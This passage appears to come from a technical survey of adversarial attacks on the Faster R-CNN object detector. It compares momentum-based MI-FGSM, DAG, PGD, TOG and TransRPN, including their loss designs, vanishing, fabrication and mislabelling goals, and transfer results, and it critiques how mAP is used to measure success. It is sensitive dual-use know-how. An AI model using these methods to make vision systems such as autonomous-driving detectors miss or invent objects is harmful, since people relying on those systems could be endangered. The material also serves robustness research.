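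When the substituted label is the detector's own box, the proposal that produced that box starts with zero box error. The slope of S is zero there, so this proposal initially adds no gradient to the box loss. Neighbouring proposals and the RPN still contribute some gradient, but the class and objectness terms probably determine the direction of the first few steps. This follows from the formula for S, but only an experiment could show whether it affects the finished attack.

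The attacker can also specify the output the detector should give. To make every object vanish, for example, the attacker uses an empty list of objects as the label, which requires no annotation.

### Steps that have no counterpart in a classifier

Between the RPN and the second stage, Faster R-CNN ranks the boxes, applies non-maximum suppression (NMS) and keeps a limited number. Each box is either kept or deleted, so backpropagation treats the outcome as fixed. The gradient shows how to change the score of a surviving box, but not whether a slightly higher score would have kept a deleted box. *ShapeShifter* (2018), a physical attack on Faster R-CNN, sums a classification loss over all the proposals and also has to approximate this pruning step. It reports that the approximation was good enough to find working attacks.

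Region pooling passes gradients back unevenly. Each pooled value is the maximum over a small area of the feature map, and only the position that supplied the maximum receives a gradient. If the same position supplies the maximum for 50 overlapping proposals, it receives the sum of 50 gradients. Objects with many proposals can therefore influence the perturbation more than objects with few.

The proposals also change during the attack because Faster R-CNN computes a new set of boxes for each altered image, whereas a classifier has the same label and list of outputs at every step. With Faster R-CNN, MI-FGSM therefore adds up gradients of a slightly different loss function at each step.

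Training mode also introduces randomness. *Faster R-CNN* randomly samples 256 anchors from the roughly 6,000 that lie wholly inside the image. At most half are positive, and the rest are negative. If an image has 20 positive anchors, every pass uses all 20 and 236 negatives, but two successive passes share only about ten negatives. *Fast R-CNN* similarly samples 64 proposals per image, a quarter of them on objects. Running the attack twice from the same image can therefore give different gradients.

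Finally, the detector resizes its input. A typical VOC photograph of 500 × 375 pixels becomes 800 × 600, so each original pixel affects several of the network's input pixels. The attacker can backpropagate through the resizing, as in the pseudocode, or perturb the enlarged image directly. In the second case, the perturbation has to still work after any later resizing.

Chow and colleagues measured this loss with TOG, their own family of iterative sign attacks. Attacking images at 600 × 600 lowered mAP from 67.4% to 2.6% at that size. Enlarging the attacked images to 800 × 800 raised mAP only to 3.9%, but shrinking them to 300 × 300 raised it to 50.2%, compared with 65.3% for clean images. They used nearest-neighbour resizing because they had found it preserved the perturbation better, so smoother methods may weaken the perturbation further.

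### What this could do to the accumulated gradient

Dong and colleagues tested momentum only on classifiers, so the effect of these steps on the running sum must be inferred. There are reasons to expect both a benefit and a drawback.

Momentum should filter out much of the noise from random sampling. With μ = 1, the sum of ten gradients contains ten times their common part, but only about √10, or 3.2, times a typical sampling error if the errors are independent. I-FGSM also averages out some of the noise, since a pixel that moves up six times and down four times still ends two steps higher, but it wastes steps on the reversals. Running both attacks with the same anchors and proposals at every step would show how much of any advantage MI-FGSM has comes from this filtering.

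Momentum has a drawback when the proposals change between steps. Suppose an attack spends four steps lowering the score of one box around a dog. At the fifth step, NMS removes that box and keeps a neighbour that still has the right label. With μ = 1, the running sum then holds four gradients for the old box and one for the new. The old gradients may still be useful because the two boxes cover nearly the same pixels. They are more likely to push the update in the wrong direction when the new proposal is somewhere else, for instance on a false object that the attack has created. A smaller μ would reduce the weight of the old gradients faster, so the value that worked best on ImageNet classifiers may not be the best one for detectors.

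### When one term sets the direction

On a detector, MI-FGSM's L1 normalisation puts the gradients from different iterations on the same scale but doesn't change the balance between the loss terms. The invented numbers below show why. They assume an image with two pixel values and only two losses, a class loss and a box loss, whose gradients are both ten times smaller in the second iteration than in the first.

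| Iteration | Class gradient | Box gradient | Sum | Sum after L1 normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−6, 14) | (−4, 15) | (−0.21, 0.79) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | (−0.6, 1.4) | (−0.4, 1.5) | (−0.21, 0.79) |

After normalisation, both iterations count equally, as intended. But the attack decreases the first pixel value both times, even though increasing it would raise the class loss, because the box gradient is larger. Normalising the class and box gradients separately would give (0.67, 0.33) and (−0.30, 0.70), which sum to (0.37, 1.03), so the first pixel value would increase. Separate normalisation requires a backward pass for each term, which makes every step slower.

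One object can dominate the sum as well. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) attacked the one-stage detector SSD with ten steps of PGD on its total loss, at ε = 8. They show images in which some objects were still detected after the attack, and say this happens because the loss for a single object has no upper limit and because a class with many boxes outweighs a class with few.

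Chen and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first caps each object's loss at β. Once an object's loss exceeds β, its gradient is zero, so only the other objects contribute to the gradient. The second part averages the loss within each class before averaging over the classes. If nine boxes in an image match people and one matches a dog, the dog's box has a tenth of the weight in an ordinary average but half in the class-wise average. They wanted more even attacks to use in training and deliberately chose SSD, so the benefit for an attack on Faster R-CNN remains to be tested.

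### Conflict between classification and localisation

The invented example assumed that the two gradients can disagree about a pixel. Zhang and Wang checked this in SSD by computing the gradients of the classification and localisation losses for the same image. The gradients differed in size, and their directions, plotted pixel by pixel, agreed only in part.

In Zhang and Wang's one-step attacks at ε = 8, attacking either the classification loss or the localisation loss made both the labels and the boxes less accurate. They measured this before NMS, on candidate boxes that matched a real object. They attribute it to the backbone that the two tasks share, since damage to its features affects both. NMS links the tasks further because it uses both scores and positions.

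They then trained detectors on attacked images to make them more resistant, using different losses to compute the attacks. The resulting mAP on VOC 2007, with ε = 8, was:

| Loss used for the training attacks | Clean images | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Classification only | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Localisation only | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
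| Sum of both | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% |
| Whichever attack raises the total loss more | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

Training on the summed loss gave the lowest accuracy on clean images and under the classification attack. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the conflict between the gradients, so they prefer to compute the two attacks separately and keep the more damaging one. An attacker could do the same by running MI-FGSM twice, which doubles the computation.

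Still, the table measures how well the trained detectors resist attack, which is only indirect evidence of the summed attack's strength. Against the ordinary detector, either loss alone already brought mAP to 1.5% or less, so comparing white-box mAP would leave almost no room for the sum to do better or worse. The study tested only one-stage detectors, so it can't show how serious any further conflicts might be in Faster R-CNN, which has two more loss terms.

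### Dense Adversary Generation

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) instead drops the box terms and rebuilds the class loss for each proposal. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, and Chen and colleagues call it the first attack algorithm for detectors. DAG appeared before MI-FGSM and has no momentum.

DAG gives a specific wrong label to every proposal whose true label isn't background. For each image, it shuffles the 21 VOC classes, including background, so that each class maps to a different one. If "dog" maps to "train", "train" becomes the target for every dog proposal in that image. The shuffle always maps one object class to background, so the detector should miss objects of that class rather than mislabel them.

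Let f_c(x, n) be the raw score for class c on proposal n, before the detector turns scores into probabilities. With the right label l_n and the wrong label l′_n, DAG lowers the sum

$$\sum_n \left[ f_{l_n}(x, n) - f_{l'_n}(x, n) \right]$$

At iteration m, it includes only the proposals that still have the right label, the active set A_m. The update is

$$r_m = \sum_{n \in A_m} \nabla_x \left[ f_{l'_n}(x_m, n) - f_{l_n}(x_m, n) \right], \qquad x_{m+1} = x_m + 0.5 \cdot \frac{r_m}{\|r_m\|_\infty}$$

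Because r_m is divided by its L∞ norm (its largest absolute value), the most affected pixel value moves by 0.5 and all others by less. The attack stops when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations.

The gradient of the summed log loss weights each proposal by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right class. A proposal that is already misclassified (p = 0.05) therefore gets 95 times the weight of one that is still classified correctly (p = 0.99). DAG avoids this by using raw scores, which don't reduce the weight of confident proposals, and by dropping misclassified proposals from the active set.

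#### Why it keeps more proposals

Xie and colleagues found that making the detector misclassify the original proposals was not enough, because it generates new proposals from the altered image and may classify those correctly. They therefore raised the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack. At 0.9, the RPN deletes a box only if it almost coincides with a higher-scoring one, and the average number of proposals grew from about 300 to about 3,000. Any box the detector might propose later is then only a few pixels from one that the attack has already made it misclassify.

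From this dense set, DAG keeps proposals that have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for its class. Raising the NMS threshold made the attack stronger, but it then needed more iterations. This supports the idea that errors spread to neighbouring boxes. It also suggests that gradients from a slightly outdated set of proposals can remain useful, which matters for momentum because it reuses gradients from earlier iterations.

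#### Results

The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007. As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. The table gives mAP:

| Backbone and training data | Clean | DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.1% | 2.0% | 60.9% |
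| VGG16, VOC 2007 | 69.1% | 5.9% | 68.7% |
| VGG16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.1% | 3.4% | 72.0% |

Shuffled perturbations did almost no harm, so the pattern matters, and size alone explains very little of the damage. DAG sets no fixed limit on perturbation size, but the root-mean-square change per pixel was only about 0.4 to 0.7 on a 0–255 scale.

DAG needed 47 iterations on average for the ZFNet detector trained on VOC 2007 and 41 for the VGG16 one. Fewer than 1% of images reached the iteration limit with proposals still active. Xie's team describe detectors as generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Their averages only partly support this, because the VGG16 segmentation network took 54 iterations, more than the VGG16 detector.

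The perturbations transferred well only between similar networks. Those computed on the ZFNet detector trained on VOC 2007 reduced the mAP of the other ZFNet detector from 61.1% to 22.2%, but that of the VGG16 detector trained on VOC 2007 only from 69.1% to 66.0%. Adding perturbations from different networks together improved transfer. R-FCN, another region-based detector, has an mAP of 76.4% with a ResNet-50 backbone. The perturbations from the two detectors trained on both datasets lowered it to 72.3% and 70.6% separately, and to 63.9% when added together. The combined perturbation is larger than either part, but size alone does not explain the drop, since a shuffled version left mAP at 76.2%.

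DAG's stopping rule may explain part of its weak transfer. A proposal leaves the active set as soon as another class outscores the original one, however narrowly, and a slightly different network may easily reverse that order. Chow and colleagues' resizing test fits this explanation. DAG images computed at 600 × 600 gave an mAP of 2.8% at that size but 31.0% at 700 × 700, whereas TOG images gave 2.6% and 6.8%. TOG's perturbations were also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

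### Accumulated perturbation and momentum

Xie and colleagues describe DAG as accumulating perturbations, and its final perturbation is the sum of all the steps. This is true of every iterative attack, including I-FGSM, and is different from momentum. Each DAG step depends only on the gradient at the current image, so earlier gradients affect it only through the changes they have already made to that image. MI-FGSM also includes earlier gradients directly in the next step.

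The difference is easiest to see with the sign operation left out. Let d_k be the normalised gradient at step k, and let μ = 1. After T steps of size α, the total perturbations are

$$\text{without momentum: } \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{T} d_k, \qquad \text{with momentum: } \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{T} (T-k+1)\, d_k$$

Over ten steps with momentum, the first gradient counts ten times and the last counts once, whereas without momentum every gradient counts once. This comparison assumes that both methods use the same series of gradients. In a real attack, they would produce different intermediate images and therefore compute different gradients.

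The two attacks also use normalisation differently. DAG never takes the sign of the gradient, so the norm determines the length of each step, and pixels with small gradients move only a little. In MI-FGSM, the norm only sets how much each iteration's gradient contributes to the momentum.

Adding momentum to DAG would partly undo the active set. Proposals that the attack had already fooled would contribute no new gradients, but their old gradients would stay in the running sum and continue to push them away from the right label. This could widen the narrow margin that makes DAG's perturbations fragile, while leaving less of the perturbation for proposals that are still classified correctly. Xie's experiments don't include this variant, so either effect could be larger.

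White-box mAP would hardly show a benefit from momentum. In the comparison by Chow and colleagues, DAG lowered a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.4% to 3.6%, and TOG lowered it to 2.6% in ten steps with ε = 8. Neither attack uses momentum, so adding it could lower mAP by at most a few more points. TOG took 1.7 seconds per image and DAG took 8.0, but DAG's perturbation had an L2 norm about 29 times smaller.

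### Vanishing, invented and mislabelled objects

Raising the training loss produces errors but does not determine which ones. Chow and colleagues distinguish three more specific goals. In a vanishing attack, the detector should report nothing. In a fabrication attack, it should report objects that don't exist. In a mislabelling attack, it should keep the boxes and give them chosen wrong classes. The attacker selects a goal through the labels, the loss terms and the direction of the step:

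| Goal | Labels supplied | Loss | Direction | Faster R-CNN mAP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | The real objects | All terms | Raise | 2.64% |
| Vanishing | No objects | Objectness | Lower | 0.14% |
| Fabrication | No objects | Objectness | Raise | 1.24% |
| Mislabelling, most likely wrong class | Same boxes, new classes | All terms | Lower | 2.14% |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | Same boxes, new classes | All terms | Lower | 1.44% |

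Vanishing and fabrication use the same loss with opposite signs. If the image is labeled as empty, every confident "object" score counts as an error. Lowering the loss removes such scores, and raising it creates more of them. An attacker can use MI-FGSM for any of the goals by adding or subtracting its step, without changing how the running sum is computed.

For Faster R-CNN, *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* uses the second-stage class loss as well as objectness in its vanishing attack, because the class loss includes a background class. This makes sense because the RPN passes on its highest-ranked boxes however low their scores. Lowering every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, and the second stage could still recognise the objects. Chow's team nevertheless reached 0.14% with what they describe as objectness alone, perhaps because the attack also disrupted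 the shared backbone's features.

The two papers also differ on mislabelling. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* uses only the class loss, while Chow and colleagues keep the box losses, with the correct boxes as labels. If Zhang and Wang's finding also holds for Faster R-CNN, a class-only attack would tend to move the boxes as a side effect. Lowering the box losses at the same time should help keep the boxes in place.

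DAG is closest to a mislabelling attack with randomly chosen classes, although Chow and colleagues classify it as untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose the result. They also say that DAG applies directly only to two-stage detectors, since it relies on the RPN for its proposals. However, Zhang and Wang report results for DAG with added sign steps on one-stage detectors, including an mAP of 0.3% on SSD. The per-proposal loss can therefore work without an RPN if other candidate boxes replace the proposals.

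The mAP values in the table are all close to zero, so they cannot show whether an attack reached its specific goal. Chow and colleagues therefore also count how many objects detected in the clean image keep their box and receive the chosen class. When the chosen class was the least likely one, the attack succeeded on fewer than 80% of objects, although nearly all of them received some wrong label.

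## MI-FGSM against PGD on Faster R-CNN, and how success is measured

The most direct test of momentum on Faster R-CNN is *MI-FGSM on Faster R-CNN Object Detector* (December 2020), in which Liu and co-authors took an existing PGD attack, kept its loss and replaced PGD with MI-FGSM. On VOC 2007, with a VGG16 backbone, PGD reduced mAP to 0.23% and MI-FGSM reduced it to 0.17%. The paper presents MI-FGSM as more stable and more powerful than PGD, but here too, scores close to zero complicate the comparison. Larsen (2022) compares 16 attacks in *A Survey on Attacks and Defenses Targeting Region Proposals in Object Detectors* and includes further results from this experiment and from the PGD attack it builds on.

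### The PGD attack behind the comparison

The PGD attack comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on Faster R-CNN object detector*. They maximised the sum of the detector's four training losses. According to Larsen, they also tried maximising only some of the losses, and the full sum worked best. Maximising the RPN's box loss alone had a much lower success rate.

Their attack did more damage than DAG in fewer iterations, both in white-box tests and in transfer. Larsen credits the additional loss terms, since DAG targets only class scores. The two attacks also scale their steps differently, which may explain part of the advantage. Neither attack uses momentum, so momentum does not contribute to the difference.

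Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on four versions of Faster R-CNN, which differed in backbone and training data, and tested each set on all four. The table shows the percentage of the clean mAP that each attack removed, as Larsen reports it:

| Attack computed on | VGG16, VOC 2007 | VGG16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | ResNet-101, VOC 2007 | ResNet-101, VOC 2007 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC 2007 | 98.6% | 94.4% | 38.8% | 34.4% |
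| VGG16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 88.7% | 97.3% | 44.7% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-101, VOC 2007 | 27.1% | 22.1% | 94.7% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-101, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 28.3% | 27.4% | 83.2% | 96.3% |

When surrogate and victim shared a backbone, the attack removed at least 75% of the victim's mAP, even if they were trained on different data. With a different backbone, it removed between 22% and 47%. Perturbations computed on VGG16 transferred better than those computed on ResNet-101.

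### Transfer with momentum

In Liu's white-box tests, MI-FGSM removed 99.8% of the mAP with VGG16 and 99.5% with ResNet-101. Perturbations from the VGG16 detector removed 99.4% of the ResNet-101 detector's mAP, and those from ResNet-101 removed 99.5% of VGG16's. PGD removed 38.8% and 27.1% in the same two transfers, with both detectors trained on VOC 2007.

If momentum caused the whole difference, its effect would be far larger than on classifiers, where it roughly doubled transfer success with one surrogate but left it well below white-box success. In Liu's experiment, changing the backbone weakened the attack by less than half a percentage point.

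The PGD and MI-FGSM transfer figures come from separate papers, so settings other than the attack may differ. Larsen says Liu's white-box comparison used the same parameters for both attacks, but he lists no PGD transfer result from that experiment. To compare transfer directly, one could compute PGD perturbations on Liu's VGG16 detector, with the same budget and number of steps as MI-FGSM, and test them on the ResNet-101 detector.

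A second control, the shuffling test that Xie and colleagues applied to DAG, would show whether Liu's perturbations were simply large enough to damage any detector. If the shuffled perturbations did little harm, the attack's transfer would have to depend on the original pattern, but if they still lowered mAP sharply, a large perturbation budget would be a better explanation than momentum.

### A gap of 0.06 points

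In the white-box comparison, PGD reduced mAP from about 70% to 0.23%, so even a perfect attack could have improved on it by only 0.23 points. MI-FGSM brought mAP 0.06 points lower than PGD did, which is a small difference even though it is about a quarter of the remaining mAP.

VOC's mAP is the average AP over 20 classes, so a gap of 0.06 points in mAP equals a total of 1.2 points of AP. The two attacks would have tied if MI-FGSM had left the AP of one class 1.2 points higher and the other 19 unchanged.

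Repeating PGD in another laboratory changed the result more than adding momentum did. Larsen lists an mAP of 0.01 out of 1, or between 0.5% and 1.5% allowing for rounding, for Wang and colleagues' PGD attack on a VGG16 detector trained on VOC 2007. Liu's PGD left an mAP of 0.23% on the same kind of detector. The two PGD results differ by at least 0.27 percentage points, more than four times the gap between PGD and MI-FGSM.

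Larsen prints Liu's two results as 0.23 and 0.17, without percent signs. Because his tables give mAP as a fraction, readers could take these to mean 23% and 17%, a gap of six points. However, the 99.8% reduction he reports from 0.70 is consistent only with a final mAP of 0.17%.

A more informative test would use smaller perturbation budgets (ε), at which PGD still leaves an mAP of perhaps 20% to 50%. Plotting mAP against ε and against the number of steps for both attacks would then show whether momentum lets an attack do the same damage with a smaller perturbation or in fewer steps.

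### Stability and strength

According to Larsen's summary, Liu argues that PGD starts from a random point, while momentum steadies the optimisation and helps it escape poor local maxima. This argument combines two claims that need different evidence.

An attack is stable if repeated runs on the same image give similar results. PGD's random start makes the runs differ, but an attacker who wants repeatable results can fix the random seed or start from the original image. To measure stability, a researcher would run each attack many times and compare the spread of the results, because a lower average mAP does not show a smaller spread.

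Variation between runs can make an attack stronger. Suppose PGD fools a detector on 90% of runs for every image, and the runs are independent. An attacker who tries three starts and keeps the best will fail on only one image in a thousand. A deterministic attack that fools the detector on 95% of images is better than a single PGD run, but repeating it produces the same result.

MI-FGSM may not be deterministic on Faster R-CNN either, because a detector in training mode samples anchors and proposals at random, so that sampling needs a fixed seed too.

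"Stable" can also mean that the steps within a single run point in similar directions, and momentum makes them do so more consistently. But similar steps don't guarantee similar final results or a higher loss.

Replacing PGD with MI-FGSM also changes two things at once, because it adds momentum and removes the random start. Four attacks would separate the effects:

| Starting point | Without momentum | With momentum |
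|---|---|---|
| Original image | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| Random point within the budget | PGD | MI-FGSM with a random start |

Comparing the cells within each row isolates the effect of momentum. Liu's comparison is between the top-right and bottom-left cells, which differ in both row and column, so even a large, repeatable gap would not show which difference caused it.

### PGD without momentum on COCO

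A more recent experiment confirms that PGD alone can reduce a detector's mAP to almost zero. Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, attacked 500 randomly chosen COCO validation images with ten steps of PGD, using ε = 16 and a step size of 2. The mAP of the ResNet50 detector fell from 33.51% to 0.02%. The same attacked images lowered the mAP of a detector with a MobileNet backbone only from 53.74% to 45.03%.

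The white-box result is lower than the 0.17% that Liu obtained with momentum, but the datasets and detectors differ, and the budgets may too, so the comparison doesn't establish that PGD is the stronger method. The result shows that an attacker with access to the gradients can remove nearly all the correct detections without momentum.

Lei and colleagues call both detectors "FastRCNN", but they almost certainly used Faster R-CNN. For the MobileNet version, they cite the Faster R-CNN paper by Ren and colleagues. For the ResNet50 version, they cite a 2021 study on training detectors with vision transformers. They don't cite the original Fast R-CNN paper for either.

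On clean images, the MobileNet detector surprisingly scores 20 points higher than the ResNet50 one, even though MobileNet is a small backbone designed for speed. A pretrained Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* reaches 37.4% on COCO, so the ResNet50 score of 33.51% is plausible for a sample of 500 images. The MobileNet score may use a looser IoU threshold, but both are labelled only as mAP. Until that is clear, the drop within each column is safer evidence than a comparison between the columns.

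The team's own attack adds a loss from a classifier trained on noisy images. In the white-box test, both this attack and PGD left 0.02% on the ResNet50 detector. When transferred to the MobileNet detector, the team's attack lowered it to 43.31%, compared with PGD's 45.03%. Momentum might also make a difference only in transfer, but the experiment doesn't include MI-FGSM.

### Why PGD results vary so much

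PGD is far weaker in some other experiments. In *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Faster R-CNN's mAP on VOC 2007 falls from 77.8% on clean images to 43.1% after FGSM and 38.8% after PGD, whereas Liu's PGD reduced mAP to 0.23% on the same dataset. On COCO, PGD in *Focused Adversarial Attacks* reduced mAP to 10.2% with a budget of 0.1, which is about 25 on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Lei's PGD reduced it to 0.02% with a smaller budget, so something other than ε must explain the difference.

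The choice of loss is one possible explanation. The focused attack computes gradients only from the detector's activations above a threshold. Its two versions left 20.4% and 5.6% on VOC, compared with 38.8% for PGD.

The same comparison lists 6.0% for a method abbreviated "MI". If this is the momentum iterative attack, its lead over PGD is 33 points, hundreds of times larger than in Liu's experiment. But PGD is much weaker here than in the other studies, so momentum is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap. Poor tuning of PGD may also have contributed.

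The number of steps also matters. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests detectors with 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps of PGD, each of size ε/k for k steps, and reports the average result. This average includes weak attacks as well as strong ones. If AP were 30%, 10%, 5% and 2% after the four attacks, the reported figure would be 11.75%, although an attacker could use ten steps and reduce AP to 2%.

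PGD can also maximise different losses. Zhang and Wang run it separately on the classification and localisation losses, while Wang and colleagues use the full sum. Researchers therefore need to know at least the loss, budget, step size, number of steps and type of initialisation before they can use a PGD result as a baseline for MI-FGSM.

### How a moved box changes average precision

Larsen lists three outcomes that Wang and colleagues counted as successful attacks: a wrong label on a correctly placed box, a correct label on a misplaced box, and a wrong label on a misplaced box. The example from Vellaichamy and colleagues, in which the box around a train moved, is of the second kind. mAP penalises this error as heavily as a wrong label.

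Take an object whose drawn box is 100 pixels square, and suppose the attack moves the detector's box 38 pixels to the right. The boxes now share 62 × 100 = 6,200 square pixels and together cover 13,800, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{6{,}200}{13{,}800} \approx 0.45$$

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detection is an error even though its label is right. It counts as a false positive, which lowers precision, and it leaves the object unmatched, which lowers recall. A box of this size can shift sideways by at most 33 pixels and still count as correct. For an object 30 pixels square, the limit is 10 pixels, so the same shift is more likely to cause an error on a small object.

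AP depends on how confident the detector is in the moved boxes. The evaluator ranks all boxes of a class by score and computes precision and recall after each one. Interpolation then replaces the precision p at recall r with the highest precision at that recall or any higher one, and AP is the area under the resulting curve:

$$p_{\text{interp}}(r) = \max_{r' \ge r} p(r'), \qquad AP = \int_0^1 p_{\text{interp}}(r)\,dr$$

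Suppose a test set has four objects of one class, and the detector places one correctly labelled box on each. AP is then 1. An attack moves two of the boxes by 38 pixels and leaves all four labels unchanged:

| Rank | Moved boxes score lowest | Precision | Recall | Moved boxes score highest | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.25 | Error | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.50 | Error | 0.00 | 0.00 |
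| 3 | Error | 0.67 | 0.50 | Correct | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Error | 0.50 | 0.50 | Correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall never exceeds 0.5, so the right half of the curve adds nothing to AP in either case. When the moved boxes score lowest, precision is 1 over the left half and AP is 0.5. When they score highest, interpolation raises the precision over the left half to 0.5, and AP is 0.25. Only the order of the scores differs between the two cases.

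Quite different attacks can produce the same AP, so an evaluator who sees only the mAP can't tell which kind of failure occurred. If the two moved boxes disappeared, AP would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the detector found all four objects but gave higher scores to four false detections, because precision at full recall would be 4/8.

False detections that score lower than every correct box don't reduce AP. This matters for studies such as *Adversarial Attacks on Faster R-CNN Model for Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which compared FGSM and PGD on street scenes from the ApolloScape dataset. PGD severely reduced accuracy and increased false detections, while FGSM had a more limited effect. A driving system may brake for a falsely detected pedestrian even if that detection barely changes mAP, so the number of false detections per image is worth reporting separately.

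The exact AP formula also matters when scores are very low. The original VOC 2007 rules average the interpolated precision at eleven recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This gives 0.55 and 0.27 for the two cases in the table, instead of 0.50 and 0.25. The effect can be much larger after a nearly perfect attack. If the highest-scoring box in one class is correct and every other detection is wrong, the eleven-point rule gives that class an AP of 1/11, or 9.1%. That adds 0.45 points to the mAP over 20 classes, more than seven times the gap between Liu's two attacks. With the area formula, the same box in a class of 200 objects adds only 0.025 points.

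### Choices that make results hard to compare

#### The reference

Xie and colleagues measure damage against human-drawn boxes, while Chow's team also measures it against the detector's output on the clean image. If a detector finds seven of ten objects and an attack then hides three of those seven, recall falls from 70% to 40% against the human-drawn boxes and from 100% to 57% against the clean output. Comparing with the clean output isolates what the attack changed, but it also counts as damage any change that corrects one of the detector's original mistakes.

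#### Absolute and relative drops

Wang and colleagues used PGD to lower the mAP of one VGG16 detector from 0.71 to 0.01 and of one ResNet-101 detector from 0.80 to 0.03. The ResNet-101 detector had the larger absolute drop (0.77 compared with 0.70), but the VGG16 detector lost a larger share of its clean score (98.6% compared with 96.3%). Readers can calculate both measures when the clean and attacked scores are reported.

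Larsen considers transfer insufficient if it removes no more than 40% of the mAP, so a small difference can change whether an attack counts as successful. Against a ResNet-101 detector, PGD perturbations from the VGG16 detector trained on VOC 2007 removed 38.8% of the mAP and would fail, while those from the VGG16 detector trained on both datasets removed 44.7% and would pass.

#### IoU and confidence thresholds

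Small shifts in box position can lower COCO's AP, which is averaged over ten IoU thresholds, without changing VOC's, which uses a single threshold of 0.5. For example, if an attack moves every 100-pixel-wide box sideways by 10 pixels, each IoU falls to about 0.82. An otherwise perfect detector would still have a VOC AP of 100%, but its COCO AP would be 70% because the boxes pass at the seven thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 and fail at the other three.

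Confidence thresholds matter because AP depends on the order of the scores, not their absolute values. An attack might lower the scores of four correct boxes from 0.9 to 0.4 without creating any false ones. AP stays at 1 if the evaluation includes all boxes above 0.05, but falls to 0 if it discards those below 0.5. In either case, a user whose software displays only boxes above 0.5 would see no boxes.

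#### Image size and sample size

Resizing can weaken a perturbation, so a study should state whether the attack altered the original photograph or the enlarged version that enters the network, and whether the evaluator resized the attacked image again. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether two attacks with the same ε were tested under the same conditions.

mAP compares two attacks less precisely when there are fewer test images. VOC 2007 has 4,952 test images for 20 classes, while Lei and colleagues used 500 images for COCO's 80 classes. At COCO's average of about seven objects per image, 500 images contain roughly 3,500 objects, or 44 per class on average. Rare classes have far fewer, so a few boxes can change their AP considerably. This hardly matters for a fall from 33.51% to 0.02%, but it could matter for the 1.7-point difference between Lei's two attacks on MobileNet.

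#### Success rate instead of mAP

Some studies report the percentage of attacks that succeed, which depends on what counts as success. Larsen gives the example of DTTACK, an attack on the one-stage detector YOLOv3. It succeeded 97.89% of the time when the aim was to make the detector mislabel the object, and 88.51% when the aim was to make the detector miss it.

For images with several objects, the success rate can depend even more on how the results for each object are combined. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the detector on each object, independently of the others. In an image with seven objects, it has a 99.2% chance of fooling the detector on at least one and a 0.8% chance of fooling it on all seven. Either figure could be reported as the attack's "success rate", and neither can be converted to mAP without the individual boxes and scores. Larsen had to leave five of his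 16 attacks out of the final comparison because four had no reported mAP and one used a different dataset.

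## Attacking the region proposal network: TransRPN

In *TransRPN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2021) used the momentum update to attack only the region proposal network (RPN), the first stage of Faster R-CNN, and their perturbations also transferred to SSD and YOLO. Attacking the feature maps of an RPN with a VGG16 backbone lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 40% to 5%. Attacking the same RPN's confidence scores instead lowered it only to 34%, so the choice of loss made a very large difference. Momentum may have helped too, but they never ran the attack without it.

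### Why the RPN looked like common ground

The idea goes back to *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (2018), an earlier paper by much the same group. Li, Tian and colleagues noted that most two-stage detectors take their proposals from one of a few standard RPNs. If the RPN proposes no correct boxes, the second stage has nothing correct to classify, whatever its design. An attacker would then need to know only the RPN.

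The 2021 paper extends this argument to one-stage detectors, which have no RPN. An RPN works much like a small one-stage detector. SSD, for example, also scores and adjusts preset anchors in a single pass, but it scores every class instead of just "object" and "no object". Li and colleagues therefore expected the RPN to share weaknesses with SSD and YOLO. The RPN also accepts images of any size, so the attacker can perturb the original photograph without resizing it.

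The argument is incomplete, because two networks can produce the same kind of output from different features. An attack that exploits the features behind one RPN's scores may not affect another detector's scores.

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, instead targeted relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a detector's output. They found that these maps are similar across detectors and computed perturbations that suppress them. Perturbations computed on YOLOv3 in ten steps with ε = 16 lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 40.7% to 17.0%. The attack used no momentum, so strong transfer between different types of detector is possible without it.

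### Three losses for the RPN

In both of Li's papers, "RPN" means the proposal network together with its backbone. The confidence loss lowers the scores of proposals that lie on real objects:

$$L_c = \sum_j z_j \log s_j$$

Here s_j is the "object" score of proposal j on the attacked image, and z_j is 1 if the proposal has an IoU above 0.5 with a drawn box and 0 otherwise. The attack minimises this sum.

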